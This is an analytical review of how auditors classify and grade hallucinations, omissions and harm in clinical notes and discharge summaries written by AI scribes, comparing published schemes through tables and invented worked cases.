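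Texts for patients can contain other kinds of error. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has one class for language that is too complex, ambiguous or unsafely simplified, and another for contradictions between sections. Its examples of hallucinations include recommendations that don't follow clinical guidelines. Read literally, this could penalise a document for accurately repeating a doctor's unorthodox advice. Auditors who want to check both the medical advice and the text's fidelity to its source would do better to label the two kinds of error separately.

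### Reasonable inferences

Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain after months of daily ibuprofen, and the doctor orders tests without naming a disease. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that if the AI scribe writes "peptic ulcer disease", it isn't a hallucination.

A team at the vendor Augnito had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 transcripts, then ran an LLM judge over the notes under two sets of instructions. The first required the judge to flag every claim that nobody had stated explicitly. The second allowed it to accept anything a trained clinician would reasonably infer. The mean hallucination rate fell from 35.2% under the first set to 9.1% under the second, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found. These figures appear to be the share of claims flagged in each note, averaged over the notes, not the share of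 notes with an error.

Their scheme has five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as supported, while speculation and contradictions count as hallucinations. Inference is hard to separate from speculation, even in theory. The team's example of speculation, recording a family history of diabetes for a patient who reported no family history, is really a contradiction.

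Only part of the fall in the rate comes from accepting inferences. The strict judge also flagged "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Few human auditors would call either an error. The paper lists ten claims from one sample consultation that changed from hallucinated to supported, and five of them are paraphrases or drug names. The lenient judge could also consult medical databases and look for evidence in every section. The team didn't test these changes separately. A similar average also doesn't show that the judge and the human reviewers flagged the same claims.

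There is a good case for accepting some inferences, because doctors often don't state a diagnosis to the patient and a plan makes little sense without one. Vachhani and colleagues add that training a model against the strict standard may teach it to suppress useful clinical reasoning.

On the other hand, the note should record what the doctor concluded, and a medically reasonable guess can differ from that conclusion. The doctor may have thought an ulcer unlikely and ordered the tests to rule it out. A plausible diagnosis is also easy to miss when checking a draft, especially at the end of a busy clinic.

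The sample note contains several claims that show how difficult the lenient rules are to apply:

- It describes the patient as "in no acute distress". The rules allow this phrase if the vital signs are normal, but nobody mentions vital signs in the transcript.
- It suggests considering an endoscopy, which the doctor never brought up. One rule accepts plans that follow clinical guidelines, and another says that a procedure nobody mentioned must count as a hallucination.
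- The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note has "15 pack-year history". That would mean an average of a pack a day, but he never said how much he smoked.

Two of the published schemes also conflict here. Vachhani and colleagues accept the description of the ulcer as "NSAID induced", meaning caused by a painkiller such as ibuprofen. The doctor stopped the ibuprofen but didn't say it had caused the ulcer, so Asgari and colleagues would class the description as a causality error.

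An auditor can avoid choosing between the two verdicts by using more than two labels. Ye and colleagues grade each sentence by the evidence for it, in this order:

1. If the record contradicts the sentence, the grade is E4.
2. If it doesn't, but the support falls below a set threshold, the grade is E3.
3. If there is enough support but it is only indirect, the grade is E2.
4. If the support is explicit, the grade is E1.

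A statement that the patient has diabetes falls under E2 if the record shows long-term metformin treatment but no diagnosis. The inference could be wrong because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. Ye and colleagues count only E3 and E4 as hallucinations. If an audit also published its number of E2 sentences, readers could calculate both a strict and a lenient hallucination rate from the same review.

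### Added certainty and a retracted splint

Even a reviewer who accepts the inference about the ulcer must decide how firmly the note may state it. Vachhani and colleagues give "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an acceptable inference, but their sample note says only "Peptic ulcer disease", although the doctor in the transcript was still ordering tests. A later reader may assume that the cause of the pain is known and stop looking for others.

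Fox and colleagues would call this a possibility written as definite, and in the four-class scheme it is a wrong output. If the doctor had said "this could be an ulcer", a reviewer using Asgari's classes might not mark an error, because the diagnosis appears in the transcript. One prompt that Asgari and colleagues tested partly addresses this by telling the model to label every problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. A reviewer can check that label like any other fact. Checking it would also catch a mistake that Gupta and colleagues found in their users' complaints, in which a scribe writes "history of" before a condition that the patient still has.

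One error in the census by Fox and colleagues didn't fit their scheme. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, then immediately corrected themselves, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three scribes recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received. Fox and colleagues argue that this isn't an invention, since the clinician mentioned the splint. They don't consider it a negation error either, because the scribe recorded an abandoned proposal as the final decision.

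The evidence for a separate class is weak. All 11 findings come from a single consultation and amount to about two distinct errors. The decision that no category fitted came from one call to a language model, and no human reviewed it. The error could also fit other schemes, as a negation in Asgari and colleagues' scheme and an E4 in Ye and colleagues', because the note contradicts the clinician's decision not to use the splint.

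Reviewers can easily miss this kind of error. Someone who searches the transcript for "thumb spica" will find the clinician proposing it and may stop before reaching the correction. Software that highlights the closest matching sentence, as Asgari's does, could make this more likely by highlighting the proposal instead of the correction. Auditors who write their own test consultations could include a few retractions to see whether reviewers read past the proposal.

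### One note under three schemes

An invented example shows how much the choice of scheme matters. A doctor phones a man who has had stomach pain for three weeks. He takes ibuprofen most days for his knee, and says his stomach is sore when he presses on it. His brother once had a stomach ulcer. The doctor says this could be an ulcer too. She suggests omeprazole, then remembers that he reacted badly to it and tells him to take famotidine instead. Reception will book a blood test.

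The scribe's note of the call has six faulty lines:

| Line in the note | Four-class scheme | Asgari and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination: upper abdomen tender | Addition | Fabrication | History written as examination |
| Examination: takes ibuprofen most days | Misplaced text | No error | Text under the wrong heading |
| Past history: stomach ulcer | Wrong output | Fabrication | Wrong person |
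| Assessment: stomach ulcer caused by ibuprofen | Wrong output | Causality | Possibility written as definite |
| Investigations: blood test done | Wrong output | Fabrication | Plan written as done |
| Plan: start omeprazole | Wrong output | Negation | No category |

The four-class scheme and the mechanisms each give six faulty lines, and Asgari's classes give five. The share of fabrications differs even more, because three of the five errors are fabrications under Asgari's definition, but Fox and colleagues have a more specific name for each of those three. A hospital using Asgari's scheme could therefore report that most of a scribe's errors are fabrications, while another hospital auditing the same scribe with Fox's scheme could report that hardly any are.

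Several of these labels are debatable. The patient did report soreness, so a reviewer could call the line about tenderness misplaced text instead of an addition. Asgari and colleagues might classify the brother's ulcer as a contextual error, because the note mixes up two people's histories. The assessment contains two mistakes, since the doctor was unsure about the ulcer and never blamed the ibuprofen. A reviewer would record one error there if counting sentences, but could record two if counting claims. The ibuprofen part would probably pass as a reasonable inference under the lenient rules of Vachhani and colleagues.

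The broad classes are also a poor guide to what needs fixing first. "Wrong output" includes both the blood test error, which could mean that nobody books the test, and the omeprazole error, which could lead to the patient receiving a drug that has already harmed him. The finer mechanisms are more useful to a developer. Instructing the model to distinguish planned tests from completed ones might fix the blood test error, but it would not fix the error about the brother's ulcer.

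Readers can get around some of these differences if auditors publish the evidence for each error with its label. Fox and colleagues have released all 618 of their findings with the relevant transcript passages, so readers who prefer another scheme can reclassify them. But the vendors' terms prevent them from reproducing the notes at length, and for some findings a paraphrase may not be enough to choose between two categories.

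## Deciding what counts as an omission

A reviewer can check a suspected hallucination by looking for support in the source record. To identify an omission, the reviewer needs a rule for what the text should have included, because an omission leaves no words to check and every summary has to leave things out.

The same readers can want a summary to be both fuller and shorter. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters commented on AI summaries of calls between doctors about transferring heart attack patients. They listed missing test results, history and examination findings that the receiving team could have used, but they also praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant parts of the calls.

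### Relevant, required or necessary

Asgari and colleagues used a very broad rule, counting every relevant transcript sentence missing from the note as an omission. This rule needs no preparation and can catch omissions that nobody would have thought to list. But sentences don't correspond one to one with facts. Leaving out an allergy that the patient described in three sentences could count as three omissions, while leaving out one sentence that named three medicines could count as only one.

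The rule also conflicted with the team's own prompts. One prompt instructed GPT-4 to be "ultra concise", but the reviewers counted every relevant sentence it left out, marking 138 omissions in 25 notes. A later prompt still required concise notes but added specific demands, such as always stating whether the patient has drug allergies and including all important negative answers, and the count fell to 84.

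A fixed list of required items settles most arguments about which details are relevant. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) checked summaries for 401 newborns leaving an intensive care unit in India against 72 fields, such as when feeding began and how long the baby received antibiotics. A blank field counts as an omission only if the chart contains evidence for that field, so a summary isn't penalized for leaving out antibiotics that a baby never had. Using the same list for every patient makes the counts easy to compare. However, an unusual event that fits none of the 72 fields can't count as an omission, even if it is important.

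Other teams count a missing fact only if its absence could affect care. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* limits omissions to information "necessary for safe and effective patient care". A rule like this can greatly reduce the count. Only about a sixth of the omissions Asgari and colleagues counted could have changed diagnosis or management. But reviewers have to predict what a later reader will need, and they often disagree. When two clinicians reviewed 250 suspected omissions for *OmitEHR* (2026), at least one called 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those.

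### MED-OMIT

An auditor can give each missing fact a weight instead of sorting facts into those that matter and those that don't. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) weights facts by how much they could help a doctor reach a diagnosis. It applies this method to the subjective section of a SOAP note, which covers what the patient reports, and uses ACI-Bench conversations cut short to remove the parts that would reveal the diagnosis.

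1. The model under test reads the conversation and writes the subjective section.
2. GPT-4 lists the separate facts in the conversation.
3. GPT-4 lists up to ten possible diagnoses. It works from the conversation, not the summary, so that it has all the information.
4. GPT-4 checks each fact against the summary and marks it as present or omitted.
5. GPT-4 rates each fact's importance to the diagnosis as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
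6. For each possible diagnosis, GPT-4 separates the facts that support it from those that count against it. Within each set, it groups facts that point to the same process in the body. A fact in a group of n facts gets a uniqueness score of 1/n.
7. Each omitted fact receives the highest of its scores, and the total is the score for the summary:

score = sum over omitted facts of max(importance, 1/n₁, 1/n₂, …)

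Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of all the groups that contain the fact.

The uniqueness score is meant to protect evidence for unlikely diagnoses. Fever, headache and chills may all point to inflammation, so a doctor who reads about two of them can still suspect it, and each scores only 1/3 for uniqueness. But if the only sign of a Listeria infection is that the patient ate iceberg lettuce, that fact is alone in its group. A summary that omits it loses a full point, even though GPT-4 might rate it as "other", worth 0.1.

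In the paper's main example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure has been feeling tired and dizzy. GPT-4's summary leaves out five facts. Her low haemoglobin scores 1 and her slightly reduced heart function scores 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers eaten on the way, and the absence of breathlessness, including when lying flat, score 0.1 each, bringing the total to 1.8. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the Vermont trip could become critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease. The low score for the absence of breathlessness is harder to defend. Breathlessness when lying flat is a classic sign of worsening heart failure, and the patient has some swelling in her legs, so many doctors would want to know that she wasn't breathless.

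Three doctors checked 330 of GPT-4's decisions about individual facts. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The second figure may be too high, because one passage in the paper's appendix indicates that the doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating before giving their own, although the printed instructions suggest otherwise.

The weights also made little difference to the paper's comparison of eight models, all now old. GPT-4's summaries had the fewest omissions, with an average of 3.72, and Llama 2's had the most, with 9.82. Dividing each model's average weighted score by its average number of omissions gives between 0.62 and 0.66 points per omission for all eight, so ranking the models by weighted score or by a simple count gives the same order. The weights are more useful within a single note, where a clinician can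 use them to decide which gaps to look at first.

MED-OMIT counts a partly missing fact as omitted, for example when the patient reported severe pain and the summary mentions only pain. In one case the summary said that a patient was trying to follow a low-sodium diet but didn't list the foods she was avoiding, and GPT-4 marked an omission. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) also counts lost detail. Its example is a text that says "antibiotic given" when the source names the drug, the dose and how often the patient received it. Few doctors would object to calling that an omission, but the same rule also applies to the missing list of foods. Schumacher and colleagues leave measuring how much of a fact is missing to future work.

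### Facts under another heading

MED-OMIT checks only the subjective section of a clinical note, so it would count the low haemoglobin as omitted even if the full note listed it among the test results.

Published schemes disagree about what counts as an omission, according to Fox and colleagues. A 2023 scheme by Ben Abacha and colleagues gives each fact a required location, so a fact in the wrong section counts as missing from the right one. A 2025 checklist by Zhou and colleagues covers one section at a time. In their own census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues instead accepted a fact that appeared anywhere in the note.

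There are good reasons both for and against counting an allergy as omitted when it appears in the history but not in the allergy list. A doctor about to prescribe may look only at the list and miss it. But someone who reads the whole note will find it, and the developer has a different problem to fix, because the model included the allergy but put it in the wrong place.

To see how much their choice mattered, Fox and colleagues had a language model re-read 40 omission candidates that their review panel had refused. The model sorted them by the reason for refusal:

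| Reason for refusing the candidate | Number |
|---|---|
| The missing fact was not material | 17 |
| The fact was stated elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| This kind of note did not require the fact | 9 |
| The refusal was a mistake | 3 |
| The transcript never contained the fact | 1 |

The panel refused 1,206 candidates from its search for omissions and verified 78. If a quarter of the refusals were due to a restatement, that would be about 300 candidates, nearly four times the number verified. This is only a rough guide to how many more omissions a stricter location rule would produce, because some of the 300 might have failed for other reasons and several could describe the same gap. The one-quarter estimate is also uncertain. An earlier check of 15 refusals found no restatements, and the model that did the sorting had been part of the panel. A physician reviewed ten of the refusals, including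 three of the restatement cases, and abstained on two of those three.

An auditor who accepts a fact anywhere in the note can still record its misplacement as a separate error. In the census, though, the panel verified only 46 of 887 candidates for text under the wrong heading. An allergy in the wrong section could therefore be counted as neither an omission nor a misplacement, because it was in the note and its position didn't seem serious enough. It would be safer to check whether each fact is in the note and whether it is where a reader would look, and to publish both results.

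### Repetition in clinical notes

Doctors often restate facts in a note for good reason. A symptom may appear in the history and again in the assessment, where it explains the diagnosis. In the repaired reference notes that Fox and colleagues used for their omission benchmark, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. The share was 52% for critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong and 20% for facts that the team classed as mere context. A model had corrected and filled in these notes, so the notes that scribes write may contain more or less repetition.

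Of the team's 126 attempts to completely delete a fact, 55 failed verification, partly because of repetition. The checkers found that the fact was still present in some form in 29 cases, that the note no longer read naturally in 28, and that the deletion had also removed another fact in 18. Some attempts failed on more than one count. Some failed because the target was too broad to remove cleanly in a single deletion, such as a patient's entire medical and surgical history.

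It was also hard to tell whether a fact had been completely removed from a note. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a deletion failed because the note still contained "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today", which the checking model classed as preserving part of the deleted fact. In the later version, the two model families on the checking panel disagreed most often about whether the fact was absent.

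A test that uses only complete deletions therefore leaves out many facts that doctors thought worth repeating. To cover those, Fox and colleagues also deleted the main statement of a fact and left another mention in place. In 61 of these altered notes, the surviving mention was a full restatement, and in 55 of the 61 it was under a different heading. All 61 count as omissions under the benchmark's rule, but the same notes would count as complete under the census's rule.

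### One note, three counts

An invented case shows how far apart the rules can be. A man sees his doctor about a cough, and the scribe produces this note:

> History: cough for three weeks, smoker. Examination: crackles at the base of the right lung. Assessment: probable chest infection. Plan: doxycycline for five days, as allergic to penicillin.

Three reviewers check a note against a ten-item fact sheet, each with a different definition of an omission. The first counts any relevant fact that is wholly or partly missing, but accepts a fact that appears anywhere in the note. The second uses a fixed list of main symptom, medicines, allergies, examination, diagnosis and treatment, and requires each to appear under its own heading. The third counts a missing fact only if its absence could change care.

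| Fact | In the note? | Any relevant fact | Fixed list | Could change care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough for three weeks | Yes | | | |
| No blood in the sputum | No | Omission | | Omission |
| Smokes ten cigarettes a day | Only "smoker" | Omission | | |
| Takes warfarin | No | Omission | Omission | Omission |
| Allergic to penicillin | Only in the plan | | Omission | |
| His wife had a similar cough | No | Omission | | |
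| Crackles at the base of the right lung | Yes | | | |
| Probable chest infection | Yes | | | |
| Doxycycline for five days | Yes | | | |
| Return if he coughs up blood or becomes breathless | No | Omission | | Omission |
| **Total** | | **5** | **2** | **3** |

Only the warfarin counts as an omission under all three rules. Doxycycline can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a colleague who didn't know about the warfarin might not arrange an extra blood test. The fixed list doesn't include the advice about when to return, which could be the most important line in the note if the cough turns out to be cancer.

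Each total could easily change by one. A reviewer who accepts "smoker" would find four omissions under the first rule, and one who accepts the allergy in the plan would find one under the fixed list. A reviewer who assumes that the next doctor will ask about blood would find two omissions that could change care.

### The source or the usual note

All three reviewers started from what was said in the consultation. There is a case for starting instead from what a doctor would normally write, because competent doctors leave a lot out of their notes. Fox and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 112 notes that they had repaired to serve as complete examples. It flagged three notes when it checked only for missing critical facts, and 40 (35.7%) when it also checked for facts that would make the record fuller but were unlikely to change what happened next. An audit that used the wider rule would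 report omissions in many notes that most doctors would consider good.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts a fact as omitted only if the reference text contains it, so a model can repeat the physician's omissions without penalty. This could hide many omissions. When Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' notes, they found an average of 5.8 material facts missing from each of the terse PriMock57 notes and 4.1 from each ACI-Bench note.

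The source record is the better place to look for omissions, and clinicians' notes are more useful as a comparison. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a scribe will want to know if the scribe's notes leave out more than its doctors' notes do. The comparison only works if reviewers apply the same rule to both. Asgari and colleagues compare their best results with an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of four omissions per note written by people. For one of the two best configurations, they cite 10 major omissions in 25 notes, or 0.4 per note. With minor omissions included, the total is 84, or 3.4 per note, which is much closer to the human figure. Even then, the two studies had different reviewers deciding what was relevant.

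Singh and colleagues scored AI and clinician summaries against the same list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI summaries averaged 0.91 for completeness and the clinicians' summaries 0.67. But the team had created the list for the study, so the clinicians presumably weren't writing with it in mind. The developers, meanwhile, had revised the AI's prompts over 15 rounds using feedback about omissions. GPT-4o mini, which had written the AI summaries, also did the scoring. It would be fairer to give clinicians the list before they write and have someone else score the summaries.

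## Grading harm and deciding that a summary is unsafe

Counting omissions gives a missing warfarin prescription the same weight as a missing mention of a patient's hobby. Auditors therefore grade each error by severity, and some also decide whether the whole text is safe to use. The grading systems range from a choice between two labels to a score calculated by multiplying three others.

### Major or minor

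Asgari and colleagues used the simplest system, which splits errors into major and minor. It is quick, which matters when the reviewers have more than 62,000 sentences to check.

Two grades, major and minor, were enough to guide the team in developing the prompts. One revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, but most were minor. It also reduced both major and minor omissions, so the team counted it among its two best. In another experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for one of the ordinary prompts, and the team rejected the idea without grading the errors further.

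An error counts as major if it could change the patient's management. This definition is too broad, because management covers nearly everything a doctor does. Errors that lead to an unnecessary blood test and errors that lead to a fatal overdose both count as major.

### Scales from 0 to 5

A longer scale can distinguish the blood test from the overdose, provided the reviewers agree on what the numbers mean. Taylor and colleagues defined only the ends of their scale, with 0 meaning negligible risk to the patient, the physician or the health system, and 5 meaning potential for serious and imminent harm. The physicians used their own judgement for the grades in between.

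*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* defines every grade. The 2026 paper is about software that asks clinicians about gaps in their documentation, and it uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to score how much each gap matters. The table lists the paper's definitions next to errors that the Davis physicians graded.

| Grade | An error the Davis physicians gave this grade | Meaning on the scale for documentation gaps |
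|---|---|---|
| 5 | The note wrongly says to continue the current metformin dose | Patient harm or a materially wrong document, such as a missing diagnosis or the wrong side of the body |
| 4 | The plan has the wrong dose of a medicine | Affects correctness but not safety, such as a wrong dose |
| 3 | The note wrongly says the patient is on methadone | Affects precision, such as the subtype of a disease |
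| 2 | The spouse's anxiety medication appears as the patient's | Affects completeness only, such as social history |
| 1 | The note includes an irrelevant detail, such as the ability to use a computer | Cosmetic, or nearly a repeat of something in the note |
| 0 | The note includes advice on substance abuse that nobody gave | No realistic effect |

A wrong dose gets a 4 on both scales. At Davis, a 4 meant a potentially serious risk to the patient, but on the other scale it means no safety risk, which is hard to defend for drugs such as insulin. This may be because that scale measures damage to the document, which can be a note, a set of billing codes or a list of orders.

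The Davis grades are also open to question, because many doctors would worry more about a false record of methadone, which interacts dangerously with other drugs, than about an unchanged metformin dose. The physicians knew their patients and may have had good reasons for their grades, but readers can't check those reasons. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the grades were subjective and that another hospital would have to calibrate the scale for itself.

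Errors graded 0 also can't be identified in the Davis results, because the published table combines "0" and "no concerns" in one row. The invented advice on substance abuse fits the survey's definition of a hallucination, but it doesn't count towards the 41 notes with hallucinations.

Worked examples of the grades, known as anchors, can reduce this uncertainty. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) provides them for grades 1, 3 and 5 in every category of risk it covers, and leaves 2 and 4 for cases in between. For advice about treatment, telling a patient to stop their insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse from the pharmacy is a 1. When each category has its own anchors, a reviewer doesn't have to compare a wrong drug with, say, false reassurance about a symptom.

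### Critical, supporting or peripheral

Fox and colleagues use only three grades but give the graders a written rubric. Roughly, a critical fact is one that could change the patient's care if lost, a supporting fact makes the record fuller, and a peripheral fact is background.

In their companion paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues measured how much two language models agreed on these grades. Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.177 without the rubric and 0.662 with it.

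The whole difference can't be attributed to the rubric, because the graders and the material also changed. The lower figure comes from two successive generations of one model family grading 171 details, and the higher one from models of two different families grading 683. One would expect models from the same family to agree more than models from different families, so the change of graders probably didn't make the rubric look more effective than it was, but the change of material might have. A cleaner experiment would have the same two models grade the same details with and without the rubric.

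The rubric also made both models grade more severely. When Fox and colleagues compared one family's grades with and without the rubric, kappa was only 0.39. A hospital that introduced such a rubric halfway through a year could therefore see its count of critical errors rise even if the notes had not changed.

The two models still gave different grades to 93 of the 613 facts in the benchmark, and the team used the lower grade each time. This is reasonable for a benchmark because it avoids exaggerating how serious the missing facts are. In an audit meant to protect patients, the cautious default would be the higher grade, at least until a clinician has reviewed the case.

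Clinicians have checked the rubric on a small scale. A physician who co-wrote the study regraded 20 verified findings from the census of three scribes, giving the same grade on 16 and one grade higher on four. An independent clinician graded another 12, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on three. Where they disagreed with the existing grades, the physician graded higher and the independent clinician tended to grade lower, so there is no sign that the rubric is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

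Fox and colleagues also had the physician grade 20 facts from the benchmark, and the physician's grade exactly matched the final grade on 70% of them. The two models had disagreed about eight of the 20. Oddly, the physician matched the final grade more often on those eight than on the rest.

No disagreement in any of these checks exceeded one grade. This offers limited reassurance, because on a three-grade scale the only larger disagreement possible is over whether a fact is critical or peripheral. A one-grade difference can also determine whether a whole note is judged unsafe, if a single critical error is enough to make it so.

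### Consequence and likelihood

All these grades describe how bad the harm could be. Anyone deciding whether to use the software also needs to know how likely that harm is.

An early study, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), used 71 pairs of summaries, one by a model and one by a medical expert, in which physicians had found one more complete or correct than the other. Physicians rated the extent of possible harm (none, mild or moderate, severe or death) and its likelihood (low, medium or high) if a clinic used the worse summary instead of the better one. The ratings therefore measure harm only relative to the better summary. If the model and the expert had both left out the same allergy, the pair might have looked equally good and never entered the analysis.

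Asgari and colleagues used a fuller system, borrowed from medical-device practice, for the errors they classed as major. Its five classes of consequence depend on both the injury and the number of patients affected.

| Class | If one patient is affected | If several patients are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (does not apply) | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected in the short term, or severe psychological trauma |
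| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected in the short term, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | (does not apply) |

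Confusingly, the words "major" and "minor" describe both errors and their consequences. An error is major if it could change the patient's care, but its consequence is Major only if it could kill or permanently disable someone.

The single-patient column also means that no error in one patient's note can be classed as catastrophic, even if it is fatal. This makes more sense for a device than for a document. A design fault in an infusion pump can injure everyone connected to one, and an AI scribe that regularly drops allergies could also harm many patients. But a reviewer reading one note at a time can't see that pattern, so someone has to collect the errors before assigning a class to it.

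The second part of the system is likelihood, which Asgari and colleagues based on how often an error occurred in each batch of 25 notes. They used five bands, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). A risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other, then combines the two parts into a risk score. A rare error with a Major consequence can therefore receive the same score as a frequent one with a milder consequence.

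The bands are very wide for this purpose. One error in 25 notes is 4%, which falls in the low band, but 4% of the 7,545 drafts at Davis would be about 300 notes. A batch of 25 also cannot establish that an error is very rare. If an error affected 11% of all notes, the batch would still have about a one in twenty chance of containing none.

A more basic problem is that the matrix is supposed to estimate the likelihood of harm, but the team entered the likelihood of an error in the draft. Most errors never injure anyone, because a clinician corrects them, another document contains the right information, or the patient is lucky. Using the error rate is cautious, but it makes the result better for comparing two prompts than for predicting injuries. Two of the vendor's employees assigned the consequence ratings.

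### Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a third score for how easily people would notice the failure. Safety teams in hospitals already use the method for other work. *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, which applies it to scanning, describes the usual steps:

1. Break the process into stages.
2. List the ways each stage could fail (the failure modes) and the possible effects.
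3. Score each failure mode and look for the causes of the most critical ones.
4. Redesign the process to reduce the risk, then test the new design and put it into use.
5. Keep monitoring, so that the improvement lasts.

The scoring formula is

risk index = probability × severity × detection,

with each score running from 1 to 10, so the index runs from 1 to 1,000. The detection score is easy to misread, because a high number means that the failure is hard to detect.

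*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to summaries written by language models. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes from the literature and brainstorming, and set 5-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then tried the failure modes and scales on 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

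The reviewers worked independently in two rounds, and their agreement improved in the second. It reached moderate to substantial for identifying the failure modes and good for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers gave the system 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted usability questionnaire, which counts as good.

These results suggest that trained reviewers can apply the system in much the same way. But they read nine summaries for each patient, so some of the improvement may have come from becoming familiar with the four charts. The results don't establish that summaries with high scores do more harm. Detectability is the hardest of the three to judge in this setting, because a reviewer who has just searched for an error has to guess whether a busy colleague would notice it.

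Multiplying the scores can put a trivial error ahead of a fatal one in the list of fixes. With three 5-point scales, the standard formula would give an index from 1 to 125. A fatal error that is very rare and moderately hard to spot would have an index of 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, while a misspelt clinic name that occurs constantly and usually escapes notice would have an index of 1 × 5 × 4 = 20.

This happens because the scores are ranks, and a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2. A radiotherapy report, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), warns that these numbers are assigned by experts and are not direct measurements of risk. On its scales, moving from rank 1 to rank 2 for either occurrence or detectability doubles the index. But the move makes a failure only twice as frequent for occurrence (from 0.01% to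 0.02%), while for detectability it makes the failure 20 times as likely to be missed (from 0.01% to 0.2%).

A hospital could avoid the worst of this problem by reviewing every failure mode with the top severity score, regardless of its index, and using the index only to rank the rest.

### From graded errors to a verdict

Someone still has to decide whether the text as a whole is unsafe. There are three common ways to do it.

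One way to grade a whole summary is by its worst error. Taylor and colleagues do this in effect when they single out notes with an error graded 4 or 5. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* also takes the highest grade as the overall risk, on the grounds that ranks can't sensibly be added. It also reports how many risk categories are present, in case several problems compound.

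Another is to add the grades up. Taylor and colleagues also calculated a quality score for each note from four types of error: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. Each type contributes

1 − (0.2 × severity),

so a note without errors scores 4 and a note with the severest possible error of every type scores 0. The median note scored 4.0, and 11 of the 356 scored less than 3.

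The remaining option is a holistic judgement, in which a reviewer reads the whole text and answers one question about it. For example, residents reviewing summaries for Carenzo and colleagues decided whether they would sign them.

An invented case shows how these rules can disagree. A woman with diabetes and high blood pressure is going home after a chest infection. She takes four units of insulin at bedtime and a blood pressure drug, ramipril, that can raise potassium. Her last blood test showed slightly high potassium, so the hospital doctor wants her GP to repeat it in a week. A model writes three drafts of her discharge summary:

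- Draft A leaves out her vitamin D tablets, invents a date for the start of her cough, and lists her husband's hay fever tablets as hers. A reviewer gives each error a 2.
- Draft B has 40 units of insulin instead of four. The reviewer gives this a 5.
- Draft C leaves out the potassium result, and says to repeat the blood test in three months. The reviewer gives each error a 2.

One hospital might reject any draft with an error graded 4 or 5, another might reject any draft that scores below 3 on the Davis formula, and a third might ask an experienced doctor whether relying on the draft could cause serious harm.

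| Draft | Worst error | Summed score | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe (2) | Unsafe (2.8) | Safe |
| B | Unsafe (5) | Safe (3.0) | Unsafe |
| C | Safe (2) | Safe (3.2) | Unsafe |

The summed score rates draft B as safer than draft A, although B is more dangerous. Under this formula, a single error can never take a note below 3, however dangerous the error is, because each type of error can subtract at most one point. Taylor and colleagues didn't propose 3 as a safety threshold, but any threshold that flags draft B would also flag draft A.

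Draft C is more worrying because its grades are reasonable. If the summary had left out only the potassium result, the GP would have repeated the test a week later and found the problem. If only the date had been wrong, a GP who saw the high potassium would probably have brought the test forward. With both errors, the patient keeps taking ramipril for three months while nobody checks her potassium, and very high potassium can stop the heart.

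When reviewers grade errors one at a time, they tend to assume that the rest of the text is right, which is wrong for the texts that need the most attention. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports that most failures in its summaries were subtle distortions or over-interpretations, and that the rare severe cases failed on both coverage and accuracy. Draft C has one coverage error and one accuracy error.

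It would be better to group errors that affect the same clinical decision, here the monitoring of her potassium, and grade each group again as a single error. This would take little time for most notes, because there would be nothing to group. Counting the categories of error wouldn't have helped, since draft A has more of them than draft C.

The holistic judgement works well here partly because the example has only one patient and a few facts. A doctor reading a real summary of a long stay might miss the link between two lines a page apart. Developers also can't tell what to fix from a verdict of "unsafe" alone, and doctors may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In the most useful audit, reviewers would probably record the individual grades as well as the overall verdict, and explain any verdict worse than the worst grade.

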